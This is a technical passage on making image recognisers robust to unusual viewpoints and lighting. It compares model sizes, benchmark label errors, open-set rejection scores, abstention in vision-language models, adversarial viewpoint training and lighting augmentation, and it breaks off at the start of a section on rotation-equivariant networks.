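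Size did not determine the ranking of the vision-language models either. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the lighter of the two Gemini models, did as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro. SigLIP, which only matches images to texts, scored far above Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model. Different training data may explain this.

Comparing models of different sizes within one family gives better evidence. In *SPINBENCH*, Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026) tested 43 vision-language models (37 according to the paper's conclusion) and plotted accuracy against size for 18 of them, from four families. SpinBench tests spatial reasoning rather than object naming. In one task, the model sees four pictures of cars from different angles and must find the one that shows a different car. In another, it sees an object and must choose how the object will look after a stated rotation. The table gives scores for three model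 sizes from each family, with sizes in billions of parameters. Scores are corrected for guessing, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Family | Sizes | Finding the different car | Predicting the rotated view of a household object |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 1, 8, 38 | −0.10, 0.96, 0.97 | −0.04, 0.01, 0.19 |
| InternVL3.5 | 1, 4, 38 | 0.41, 0.94, 0.95 | 0.08, 0.00, 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3, 7, 32 | 0.54, 0.95, 0.98 | −0.05, 0.03, 0.04 |
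| Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | 0.04, 0.35, 0.82 | −0.01, 0.04, 0.04 |

Larger models did much better at matching cars, the task closer to recognition. InternVL3.5 was nearly perfect at 4 billion parameters, while Gemma 3 was still well short at 12 billion, so the table doesn't support a common threshold, although Zhang and colleagues describe a sudden jump at about 7 to 8 billion. A family's design and training evidently affect how large a model must be. Predicting a rotated view hardly improved with size in any of the four families, though GPT-5 scored 0.45 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.54, compared with 0.67 for people. The cameras moved only horizontally around the objects, so neither task included views from below.

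A larger model can also improve on average without improving in the worst case. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) distorted the images from 869 multiple-choice questions in 133 ways, such as blurring, darkening and flipping.

| Qwen3-VL model | Accuracy on clean images | Errors on distorted images, relative to Gemma 3 12B | Accuracy under the worst distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
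| 4 billion | 88.4% | 77.5% | 62.1% |
| 8 billion | 90.2% | 70.8% | 60.0% |
| 30 billion | 90.7% | 62.9% | 61.3% |

The largest model made the fewest errors overall, but under its worst distortion it was no better than the smallest. Comparisons within this family do not isolate the effect of size, because the largest model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. In the InternVL3.5 family, the 14-billion model made more errors on distorted images than the 8-billion one. These distortions alter flat pictures, so the results do not show how the models handle rotated objects.

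The effect of a larger model also depends on which part is enlarged. CLIP has one network for images and another for texts. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) compared a tiny text network with a giant one in three training runs each, and the tiny one scored higher every time, by 0.81 points on average. But *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), which used a different training set, found that enlarging the text network raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.89 points. It also found that 2-billion-parameter models became more accurate as the number of different training images rose from 1 to 5 billion, with the number of training steps held constant. More varied data can therefore help without a larger model. Developers can also keep the model the same size and change the training task, for example to multi-view learning.

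### When the test misstates the model's accuracy

A developer may pay for a larger model to fix apparent errors that are really caused by faulty test labels. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, checked the labels of 31,250 ImageNet test photographs in 625 categories. Many photographs showed several objects, and some had the wrong label. With the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 90%, so the gap between them shrank from 13.7 to 7.7 points. Part of GPT-4o's gain came from the 4.3% of photographs that showed nothing from ImageNet's list of categories, for which the researchers accepted any answer.

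Strict matching of names also caused some correct answers to be marked wrong. When given all 1,000 category names, LLaVA-OneVision answered with a name outside the list for 26.8% of the photographs. Its accuracy was 52.8% when all these answers were counted as wrong, and 62.8% when each was replaced with the listed name closest in meaning.

Multiple-choice tests, by contrast, overstate how well a model recognizes objects. On a sample of 625 photographs with the original labels, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when the three wrong options were random, 90.7% when they were names that a classifier tends to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when it had to choose from all 1,000 names. Gemini's near-human score on turned objects came from choosing between the right name and one plausible wrong name, so it does not show that Gemini could name the objects without being given options.

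### What to measure before paying

The comparison should use two or three model sizes from the same release of one family, with the same pictures, question and scoring for each. The developer should also check whether the larger models have a larger image network or only a larger language network. The pictures should show the objects that the recogniser will be used on, both in ordinary conditions and in the views and lighting that cause errors, and some pictures should contain no object. People should also name the objects in these pictures, so that the developer can remove pictures whose objects nobody can identify.

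For each model size, the developer should record accuracy in ordinary conditions, accuracy in each difficult condition, the lowest of these accuracies, and the rate of false recognition. A larger model can be more accurate on difficult pictures and still lose as much accuracy when the lighting or viewpoint changes. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85% on upright objects and from 50% to 55% on turned ones, turning the object still lowers accuracy by 30 points.

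Small gains may be due to chance. Suppose that, out of 400 difficult pictures, the larger model correctly classifies 50 that the smaller one got wrong but misclassifies 30 that the smaller one got right. The net gain is 20 pictures, or 5 percentage points. The uncertainty depends on the 80 pictures that only one model got right. The 95% interval is about 20 ± 1.96 × √80 pictures, or 0.6 to 9.4 percentage points, so the true gain could be close to zero.

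The trend across model sizes shows how large a model would need to be. If the error rate on difficult pictures is 30% at 4 billion parameters and 24% at 8 billion, doubling the size removes a fifth of the errors. At that rate, reaching 5% would take about seven more doublings, to roughly a trillion parameters. But trends can change abruptly, as InternVL3's did when its score for matching cars rose from 0.23 at 2 billion parameters to 0.96 at 8 billion. If the larger model can be rented, running it on the same few hundred pictures is more reliable than extrapolating and costs little compared with deploying it.

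| Result as size increases | Decision |
|---|---|
| Errors in difficult conditions fall, and the larger model meets the requirement in a trial | Buy the larger model |
| Accuracy rises equally in ordinary and difficult conditions, and the requirement is still far off | Choose a remedy for the view or the lighting |
| The average improves but the worst condition does not | Buy only if the average error rate is what matters |
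| Misses fall but false recognition does not | Give the recogniser a way to answer that nothing is there |
| All the sizes tested score close to guessing | Ignore the trend and try a much larger model or a different family |

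## Letting the recogniser answer that nothing is there

A classifier represents each picture as a point in a space of internal features. *Managing the unknown* (2023) explains that training divides this whole space among the labels. If no label means "nothing here", the classifier therefore labels even a picture of a blank wall as some object, however far its point lies from those of the training images. Training on more photographs of known objects moves the borders between the labels' regions but doesn't create a region for "none of these".

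Open-set recognition methods aim to let a classifier reject a picture. Most leave the trained network unchanged and calculate a score for how familiar the picture looks. The classifier labels the picture if the score passes a threshold and rejects it otherwise.

### Confidence and energy

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability:

$$\max_i p_i = \frac{e^{z_{\max}}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

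Here $z_{\max}$ is the largest of the raw scores $z_j$. A developer might refuse every picture for which this value is below 0.5. But softmax discards the size of the raw scores. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information, the energy:

$$E = -\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Large raw scores give a low energy, so the classifier gives no label when the energy is too high. The three-label classifier from the first section shows the difference.

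| Picture | Raw scores | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the labels well | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | −2.41 |
| Matches the labels badly | −8, −9, −10 | 0.67 | 7.59 |

No confidence threshold can separate these pictures, but an energy threshold of 0 accepts the first and rejects the second. The logarithm of the highest probability equals the energy $E$ plus the largest raw score $z_{\max}$. This sum is −0.41 for both pictures because the difference in their largest raw scores cancels the difference in energy.

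Liu and colleagues give a real example from a classifier trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. The classifier assigned a confidence of 1.0 to a picture from one of those categories and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The researchers also tested both scores on six collections of unfamiliar pictures, with each threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. On average, the confidence threshold wrongly accepted 51.0% of the unfamiliar pictures, and the energy threshold 33.0%.

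They argue that energy, unlike confidence, follows how probable a picture is under the training data, but ordinary training does not guarantee this. Adding 10 to every raw score lowers the energy by 10 but leaves the class probabilities unchanged, and training only rewards correct ones. Energy works when a network gives familiar pictures larger scores, and networks differ in this. In *DAVIS*, Hassan et al. (2026) compared the two thresholds on ImageNet classifiers, again keeping 95% of familiar pictures. With DenseNet-121, energy accepted 53.0% of unfamiliar pictures and confidence accepted 64.6%, but with EfficientNet-b0 energy accepted more (80.5% against 67.1%).

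Energy also fails when raw scores grow as pictures become less like the training data. If doubling every pixel value changes the scores from 5, 1 and 0 to 10, 2 and 0, the energy falls from −5.02 to −10.00, which wrongly marks the altered picture as more familiar than the original.

### Examples of "none of these"

A developer can set the energy levels directly by training on unfamiliar pictures. Liu and colleagues added a penalty whenever a familiar picture's energy rose above one limit or an unfamiliar picture's energy fell below another. This cut the share of unfamiliar pictures that the CIFAR-10 classifier accepted from 33.0% to 3.3%.

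The gain depends on which examples the developer collects. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods using AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random familiar picture as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Random guessing scores 50%. On the 100-category CIFAR-100 dataset, training on unfamiliar pictures raised the score from 80.3% to 88.3% when the test pictures resembled the added ones. Several methods without such training scored higher when the test pictures did not resemble them. If a detector reports faces in wood grain, adding pictures of wood grain to its training set may therefore do little to stop it reporting faces in clouds.

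CLIP-style models need only words. The developer adds names of things outside the list, and the model refuses a picture if too little of its total similarity falls on the known names:

$$s = \frac{\text{similarity to known names}}{\text{similarity to known names} + \text{similarity to extra names}}$$

OpenMax, from *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), adds an "unknown" class to an ordinary classifier, so the probabilities of the known classes no longer have to add up to one. It assigns pictures far from every known class to "unknown".

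### Distance from the training data

Distance can also serve as the score itself, an idea that radial basis function networks build into the classifier. One version measures how far a picture's features lie from the nearest stored training pictures. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far they lie from a class average $\mu$ and allows for how much each feature normally varies. For uncorrelated features $f_k$ with standard deviations $\sigma_k$, it is

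$$d^2 = \sum_k \frac{(f_k - \mu_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}$$

A difference of 2 adds 16 to the sum if the feature's standard deviation is 0.5, but only 0.25 if it is 4.

How well distances work depends on the network's features. Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on unfamiliar objects similar to ImageNet's and measured an AUROC of 55.4% for the basic Mahalanobis method, barely better than guessing, compared with 76.0% for softmax confidence. Newer versions do much better on newer networks. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tried 21 scores on eight classifiers and found that a Mahalanobis method was the best for six of the classifiers.

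### How many unfamiliar pictures still get a label

The table shows the results of Rozumnyi and colleagues for EVA02-L, their most accurate classifier. The threshold keeps 95% of the familiar pictures.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because each comes from whichever of the 21 scores did best on that collection. A developer has to choose a score before knowing what the recogniser will be shown.

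Fi-ImageNet-1k, the hardest collection, contains 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that show something outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories. One shows a fish called a Denison barb but is labelled "electric ray". The people who labelled ImageNet had already got these pictures wrong, so the 65% figure reflects hard cases and is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use.

Extra names helped on the same photographs. Without them, eight CLIP-style models wrongly accepted an average of 77.8% of the unfamiliar objects. That average fell to 74.6% with names from a general dictionary, to 58.6% with close relatives of each known label that a GPT model had listed, and to 13.8% with the true names of the unfamiliar objects. The models can therefore tell most of these objects from the known ones, but only if the developer correctly guesses what they will be.

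Nearly all of these pictures contain an object, so they are weak evidence of how a recogniser would respond to a blank wall or a face-like pattern in wood grain. Fi-ImageNet-1k's annotators excluded pictures without an object. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) includes a camera-trap test that counts empty frames and 90 animal species as unfamiliar. Nine CLIP-based methods scored between 57.6% and 78.7% AUROC, but the paper does not report results for the empty frames separately, as a test for false recognition should.

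### Abstention in vision-language models

Vision-language models can refuse in words, but they rarely do so unless prompted. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) tested 11 models on 300 questions about photographs, half of them unanswerable from the picture. They first asked each question normally, then asked whether it was answerable.

| Model | Unanswerable questions refused when asked normally | Unanswerable questions identified when asked outright | Answerable questions identified when asked outright |
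|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 93.3% |

Asking outright is therefore an easy remedy for some models, but it would have led Claude Haiku 4.5 to refuse most of the questions it could have answered. Most of the unanswerable questions in the full collection concerned details that were too small or hidden, and only about a tenth concerned something absent from the picture.

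He and Chen also found that the internal features of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, separated answerable from unanswerable questions well even while the model was answering both. After they trained it to first output a decision to answer or refuse, its share of correct decisions rose from 56.7% to 86.3%.

Giving a model the option to reject every answer does not ensure that it will do so when it should. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave 27 models multiple-choice questions that always included "None of the above". Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall accuracy, 77.3%, but chose that option for only 51.8% of the questions where it was correct. On a smaller set of questions given to both people and models, people chose it 67.5% of the time when it was correct, and the best model 52.5%. The human figure comes from only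 40 answers.

For 20 open models, the researchers then added an instruction to choose "None of the above" when the evidence was insufficient. Correct refusals rose from 25.7% to 37.4%, but wrong refusals also rose, from 5.2% to 11.2%. To see whether the models had become better at telling the two cases apart, the researchers calculated

$$d' = z(\text{correct refusal rate}) - z(\text{wrong refusal rate})$$

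where $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model that merely becomes readier to refuse raises both terms and leaves $d'$ about the same. The average fell slightly, from 1.15 to 1.02, so the instruction had only moved the threshold. Even when random noise replaced the picture, the models picked a concrete answer for nearly half of the questions.

Such an instruction can reduce accuracy much more. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a similar one with LLaVA-1.6, a small older model, in *Dr. No*. The model refused 93.8% of unanswerable questions, up from 33.2%, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 37.5% to 6.1%. A threshold on the model's uncertainty had smaller effects, giving 49.8% correct refusals and 29.0% accuracy.

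### Familiar objects that look unfamiliar

A classifier's confidence may be as low for a bus on its side as for a kind of object that was not in its training data. When Alcorn and colleagues rotated objects, the typical correct answer had a confidence of 0.41, so rejecting answers below 0.5 would have turned it into a miss.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proposed measuring this problem with tests that count known objects as familiar even when their appearance has changed. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on ImageNet, adding corrupted photographs, pictures in other styles and newly collected photographs of the known categories. The AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods also lost more than 10 points. At 60.8%, the unfamiliar object scores as more familiar than the known one in about 39% of pairs. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that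 detectors rated corrupted photographs of known objects as less familiar than objects of new kinds.

Some of those refusals do no harm. The classifier's accuracy was 76.2% on ordinary photographs but fell to 54.4% when Zhang and colleagues included the altered ones, so it would have mislabelled many of the pictures that a threshold rejects. *ImageNet-OOD* therefore separates detecting new classes from detecting likely errors. If the classifier would have called a distorted dog a cat, refusing to label the picture is a mistake when the task is to detect new classes, but correct when the task is to detect likely errors.

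Noda and colleagues changed the appearance of both known and unknown objects, and all nine CLIP-based methods lost between 3.7 and 7.3 points. None of these experiments isolated rotation in depth or a change in the light's position, so they show that the trade-off exists but don't measure its size for pose or lighting. Vision-language models have a related problem. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested them on spatial questions about partly hidden objects, and no model both refused more than 55% of the unanswerable cases and was right in more than 55% of its refusals.

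A tester can use rendered objects to measure how many errors a threshold prevents and how many correct answers it loses, by setting the threshold on upright views and then applying it to turned ones. Suppose a recogniser without a threshold names 60 of 100 turned objects correctly and 40 wrongly. With the threshold, it answers for only 40 of them, 36 correctly and 4 wrongly.

| | Right name | Wrong name |
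|---|---|---|
| Answered | 36 | 4 |
| Refused | 24 | 36 |

Accuracy among the answers the recogniser gives rises from 60% to 90%, but it correctly names 24 fewer objects. Reporting only the 90% makes the viewpoint problem seem solved. The report should include all four counts and the share of empty pictures that still get a label.

### When a refusal helps

Declining to identify an object is useful if the system can then take a better step. A robot that does not recognise a turned stretcher can move its camera and look again, but a fixed camera facing a low sun gains little from a second look.

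When a person checks the refused pictures, the threshold should depend on the costs of wrong labels and checks. If a wrong label costs 20 times as much as a check, refusing is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 1 in 20, assuming the person is always right. The developer should estimate that chance from labelled pictures with similar scores, not from the softmax probability. The checks also need staff, since a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar pictures sends 5,000 out of every 100,000 to a person unnecessarily.

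The result of the check must also reach people before they act, which did not happen with the crisp packet in Baltimore County.

Some systems cannot wait when the recogniser declines to answer. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car on a highway, which cannot pause its perception while the images look unfamiliar. Unless the car has another sensor or a safe way to slow down, a refusal leaves it without the same information it would lack if the recogniser had missed the object.

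A system that records "cannot tell" as "nothing there" can hide its failures. "Nothing there" is correct for a blank wall but a miss for a gun in deep shadow, and a guard who sees no alarm has no reason to look. The recogniser should therefore report the two answers separately, and the operator should track how often "cannot tell" occurs for each camera and time of day. If a camera's "cannot tell" results occur mostly at dusk, the problem is lighting, and changing the threshold won't solve it.

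## Training on difficult views and lighting

A recogniser that gives no label to an overturned bus avoids a wrong answer but still fails to recognise the bus. The most direct fix is to train the network further on pictures with the views and lighting that cause its errors.

A developer can choose training pictures at random or search for ones that the current network gets wrong. If a network misnames a chair from 5% of camera positions, only about five of 100 random pictures of the chair will give it an error to correct. A search can produce 100 pictures that the network gets wrong, but it needs much more computation. Searching does not always help. In Madan and colleagues' experiment with lists of numbers, adding the discovered errors to the training set brought no gain.

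### A search inside the training

The best-known method for training on difficult camera positions repeats the search for them as the network changes. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) call it VIAT in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*. They first reconstruct each object as a neural radiance field, a small network that learns the object's colour and density at each point in space from photographs. It can then render the object from new camera positions. Six numbers describe a position $v$, three for the camera's rotation and three for its location.

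VIAT then solves a minimax problem:

$$\min_W \sum_i \max_{p_i} \Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_i}\, L\big(f_W(R_i(v)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda H(p_i) \Big]$$

Here $R_i(v)$ is the picture of object $i$ from position $v$, $y_i$ is the object's correct label, and $f_W$ is the network with weights $W$. The loss $L$ is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is that probability, so the loss is 0.11 when $p = 0.9$ and 4.6 when $p = 0.01$. The inner step searches for a distribution of positions $p_i$ with a high average loss, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

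The entropy $H(p_i)$ measures how spread out the positions are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Without it, the search could settle on one difficult view of each object, and the network could learn that view but still fail from others. Each distribution also combines 15 clusters, because an object can have several difficult regions, such as its back and underside.

Training starts from a classifier that has already learned from ordinary photographs.

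1. For each object, the program renders pictures from 100 positions drawn from the current distribution and measures the loss. It shifts the clusters towards positions with a high loss and repeats this 50 times.
2. It draws positions from the resulting distributions and trains the network on the rendered pictures, mixed with ordinary photographs at a ratio of 1 to 32.
3. It picks one object per category, updates that object's distribution against the changed network, and returns to step 2. Training lasts for 60 rounds.

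Updating only one object per category saves time. The researchers found that similar objects, such as different sofas, are difficult to recognize from similar positions, so the program sometimes uses one object's distribution to render another in the same category.

### Accuracy before and after

Ruan and colleagues made 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 ImageNet categories, trained on 90% of them and tested on the rest. The table compares VIAT with adding ordinary views to the training images, such as a hot dog seen from above, and with adding random views.

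| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, difficult views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, difficult views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| Ordinary views added | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| Random views added | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| Difficult views added (VIAT) | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

VIAT greatly improved accuracy on difficult views and barely changed it on photographs. But random views alone produced 24.5 points of ResNet-50's 50.6-point gain, and 38.2 of ViT-B/16's 54.0. Much of the benefit therefore came from filling in missing views, so it makes sense to try random views before searching for difficult ones. *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that VIAT takes about 400 GPU hours for ResNet-50 with 1,000 objects.

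The gains were much smaller on pictures from other sources. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 28.15% to 38.96% on ImageNet-V, an older collection of difficult views, and from 35.92% to 37.39% on ObjectNet's photographs. The difficult views in the table came from the same kind of search and renderer as the training pictures, so the gains on them probably overstate the benefit in real scenes.

VIAT helped with objects that were not in the training set. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) write in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* that the earlier adversarial training by Alcorn and colleagues had helped only with known objects. But the new objects in the table belonged to the 100 training categories, so the result does not show that a network trained on difficult views of chairs will recognise an overturned bus.

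### Extending the method to vision-language models

Omniview-Tuning applies a similar idea to CLIP-style models without rendering new pictures during training. The researchers collected 4.6 million pictures showing about 95,000 objects from many sides and used a vision-language model to caption them. Because that model often misnamed objects in unusual views, they included the correct category in its instructions.

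Before each pass through the data, the program calculates a weighted average $c_i$ of the features of all the pictures of object $i$. It then selects the five pictures whose features $z_{ij}$ are furthest from that average. Apart from a margin term, the objective is

$$\min_W \Big[ L_{\text{captions}} + \lambda \sum_i \max_{|O_i|=5} \sum_{j \in O_i} d(z_{ij}, c_i) \Big]$$

where $L_{\text{captions}}$ is CLIP's usual loss for matching pictures to texts, $d$ is a distance and $O_i$ is the set of selected pictures. The inner maximum requires only sorting. If 95 pictures of a teapot have similar features and five pictures from below do not, training pulls those five towards the rest. Leaving the other 95 alone is meant to protect what the model already knows, as is training only a small set of added weights.

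The table shows the accuracy of two sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

| Test | ViT-B/32, before | ViT-B/32, after | ViT-L/14, before | ViT-L/14, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult rendered views (ImageNet-V+) | 37.1% | 59.5% | 53.2% | 69.8% |
| Photographs of unusual poses (OOD-CV) | 46.9% | 52.8% | 52.4% | 57.3% |
| ImageNet | 66.5% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8% | 65.0% | 83.7% | 79.2% |
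| Artistic renditions | 61.0% | 50.3% | 74.5% | 71.3% |

Accuracy rose on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100 and the artistic renditions, especially for the smaller model. The last two are better checks of whether the models kept their general abilities, because the tuning also used ImageNet's training photographs. The large gain on ImageNet-V+ may also be inflated. That test contains 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 ImageNet categories, and the training pictures included the VIAT objects, which fit the same description. Checking for shared objects would make a repeat of the test more reliable.

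The researchers also put a tuned image network into LLaVA-13B, a model that describes pictures in words. Under the strictest scoring, the model then named the right object in 26.4% of the ImageNet-V+ pictures, up from 21.2%. The improvement did not carry over to the real photographs of unusual poses, where its score went from 48.6% to 48.2%.

Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) followed up with *AdvDreamer Unveils*, in which they found difficult three-dimensional changes from a single photograph of an object, without needing to photograph it from many sides.

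### Predicting a view instead of searching for one

These results are from 2024 or earlier, on networks that are now old. A newer method improves a recent network without searching for errors. In *MV-JEPA*, Zhao, Payani and Ding (2026) trained V-JEPA 2, a video-trained network, to predict the features of an unseen view of an object from several pictures of it. They alternated this with the network's original training task so that it would not lose earlier skills. The extra training took about 18 hours on one GPU.

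They then tested whether the network could match two views of the same product, choosing among 20 products of the same type. All the extra training in the table used the same data sources and number of updates.

| Extra training | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| None | 52.82% |
| One view at a time | 50.63% |
| Several views, without predicting a new one | 55.79% |
| Several views, predicting a new one | 62.18% |

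Most of the gain came from training the network to predict an unseen view. More training on the same pictures did not help by itself. A classifier trained on the network's features had an ImageNet accuracy of 76.57%, compared with 76.74% before. The matching test is evidence that the features change less with viewpoint, but it did not test whether the network labels objects correctly.

In robot navigation, too, adding views helped more when the training task also changed. In *View Invariant Learning for Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments*, Sun, Weng and colleagues (2025) varied the height and tilt of a simulated robot's camera. Retraining on the varied views raised the robot's success rate in new buildings from 46.8% to 49.8%. The rate reached 54.6% when they also trained the network to choose the same next steps from a varied view as the original model chose from the standard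 view, and to produce similar features for both views.

Adding synthetic views can greatly help a model that has seen only one camera position. In *InfiNoVA* (2026), a robot arm succeeded in 65.3% of trials with the camera in its training position but in only 7.5% with the camera moved at random. Training on generated views raised the success rate with the moved camera to 40.5%.

### Training with changed light

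Developers can also search for difficult lighting. In *Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection* (2026), a second program learns to alter each training picture in ways that are hard for the detector, while the detector learns to find seedlings in the altered pictures. The second program runs only during training, so it does not slow the finished detector.

Another option is to train on more realistic images. *RoHIL* (2026) uses a video generator to relight recordings of a robot at work while keeping the objects and their materials the same. Each recording yields five versions with different lighting, and the robot's recorded actions remain correct for all of them.

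Zhu and colleagues trained a network to keep track of the lighting as well as ignore it. They rendered views from about 100,000 camera positions in a virtual house under ten lighting setups. The network learns only which pictures share a lighting setup, and does not estimate the light's direction, colour or brightness.

The network's output has two parts. Training makes the larger part similar for pictures taken from nearly the same position, whatever the light, and the smaller part similar for pictures with the same lighting setup, whatever they show. For a picture and a matching partner $p$, the loss is

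$$\ell = -\ln \frac{e^{s_p/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{s_b/\tau}}$$

where $s_b$ is the picture's similarity to each picture $b$ in the comparison and $\tau$ is a constant, here 0.2. If the partner's similarity is 0.8 and two other pictures have similarities of 0.4, the loss is 0.24. If all three similarities are equal, it is 1.10. The total loss adds the two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{content}} + \alpha L_{\text{light}}$$

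The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1 and reserved an eighth of the output for lighting. They then froze the network and trained only a simple classifier on top for the classification tests, but trained the network further for detection. The table gives averages and standard errors over three runs.

| Test | Content only | Content and light |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 20.23 ± 0.12% | 21.70 ± 0.38% |
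| Objects in dark photographs (ExDark) | 28.7 ± 0.4% | 28.9 ± 0.2% |
| Type of lighting in dark photographs | 50.1 ± 0.4% | 52.8 ± 0.2% |
| Detection, average precision (Pascal VOC) | 48.6 ± 0.1% | 48.9 ± 0.2% |

The gain on ImageNet is probably real but small. The gains on dark photographs of objects and on detection could be due to chance. ImageNet accuracy is low for both networks partly because they learned their features from a single virtual house. None of these tests compared images of the same object under different lamps, so they do not show that the method prevents errors when the light changes.

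Accuracy depends on how the network divides its output between content and light. Giving half of the output to light reduced ImageNet accuracy to 19.36%, below that of the ordinary network. Replacing the rendered light with simple edits to brightness, contrast and colour produced only marginal gains, which is consistent with the fact that such edits cannot move a shadow.

### When robustness to light removes colour

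Training a model to ignore changes in lighting can also make it ignore colour. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, a study from July 2026, tested models that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. An optimised spotlight cut the success rate of one model, OpenVLA, from 84.0% to 1.6% on one set of tasks, and to about 11% and 10% on two others.

The researchers tried a standard remedy on a smaller model, SmolVLA, randomly changing the colours, brightness, contrast and sharpness of its training images. The remedy worked on the first set of tasks. Under the spotlight, the original model's success rate fell from 81.2% to zero, while the retrained model still succeeded 78.8% of the time.

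A test with greyscale images showed that the retrained model had learned to do the tasks without using colour. It scored 80.1% in greyscale and 79.4% in colour, while the original model's success fell to zero in greyscale. A real robot then had to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. Under normal light, the original model succeeded in 78.8% of trials and the retrained model in 48.8%, about the rate expected from choosing a ball at random. In 90.2% of its failures, the retrained model picked up a ball of the wrong colour.

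A model that is invariant to changes in hue responds the same way to a red ball and a blue one, so it cannot follow an instruction to pick up the red ball. This invariance would not harm a recogniser that only has to detect balls.

The remedy was to leave hue unchanged in the training images and vary only the other properties. SmolVLA then picked the right ball in 95.0% of trials under normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. After the same training, a second model, π0.5, succeeded in only 51.3% of trials under normal light, and it picked the wrong ball in every failure. Its success rate before this training was 47.5%, no better than chance, so preserving hue did not give it an ability it lacked.

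Developers can also limit invariance to one part of a model. In *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (2026), training makes only the model's compact description of movement independent of the camera angle, while its description of the whole scene can still change with the angle.

### What to measure again

A developer should run these tests before and after the extra training, and also on a control copy trained for just as long on ordinary pictures.

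| Measure | Test |
|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary photographs, including collections that the extra training did not use |
| Unseen objects | New objects from the training categories, and separately objects from categories that received no extra views |
| Unseen angles | Camera positions outside the training range, and a new search against the retrained network |
| Colour-dependent tasks | Objects that differ only in colour, and the same pictures in greyscale |
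| False recognition | Blank walls, noise, and textures or objects that resemble the trained categories |

The developer should report the training range of camera positions along with the scores. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) notes that high scores are not evidence of performance from unseen viewpoints if the training and test cameras cover the same positions. In the navigation study, Sun and colleagues tested a camera 10 centimetres lower and tilted 10 degrees further than any in training. Success rose from 36.3% to 47.5%, compared with 50.2% when the training range extended to that position. Most of the benefit carried over to a position slightly outside the range, but the result does not show what happens much further away.

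Training on difficult views found by a search could increase false recognition. The search selects views with a high loss, which can include views that hide nearly everything distinctive about an object. Training on such a view teaches the network to answer "jeep" when the picture contains little evidence of one, which could make it more likely to report a jeep in a picture of bare metal. The tests of VIAT and Omniview-Tuning described above all used pictures that contain an object, so they cannot show whether this happens. A sensible precaution is to have people name the object in a sample of the discovered views, and to remove the kinds of view in which nobody can identify it.

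## Correcting the view before recognition, or building the symmetry into the network

Training on difficult views helps most with views like those in the training set. A developer can instead design the network so that its answer cannot change when the picture rotates. Another option is canonicalisation, which leaves the network unchanged and turns each picture to a typical view before recognition.

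### Four orientations of every filter

An ordinary convolutional network must learn separate filters for horizontal and vertical edges. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, removed this duplication by applying each filter at four orientations, a quarter turn apart.

A two-by-two-pixel filter with +1 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row responds to a bright area above a dark one. The table shows the responses to a tiny picture, half bright (1) and half dark (0), before and after a quarter turn clockwise.

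| Picture | Filter at 0° | At 90° | At 180° | At 270° | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
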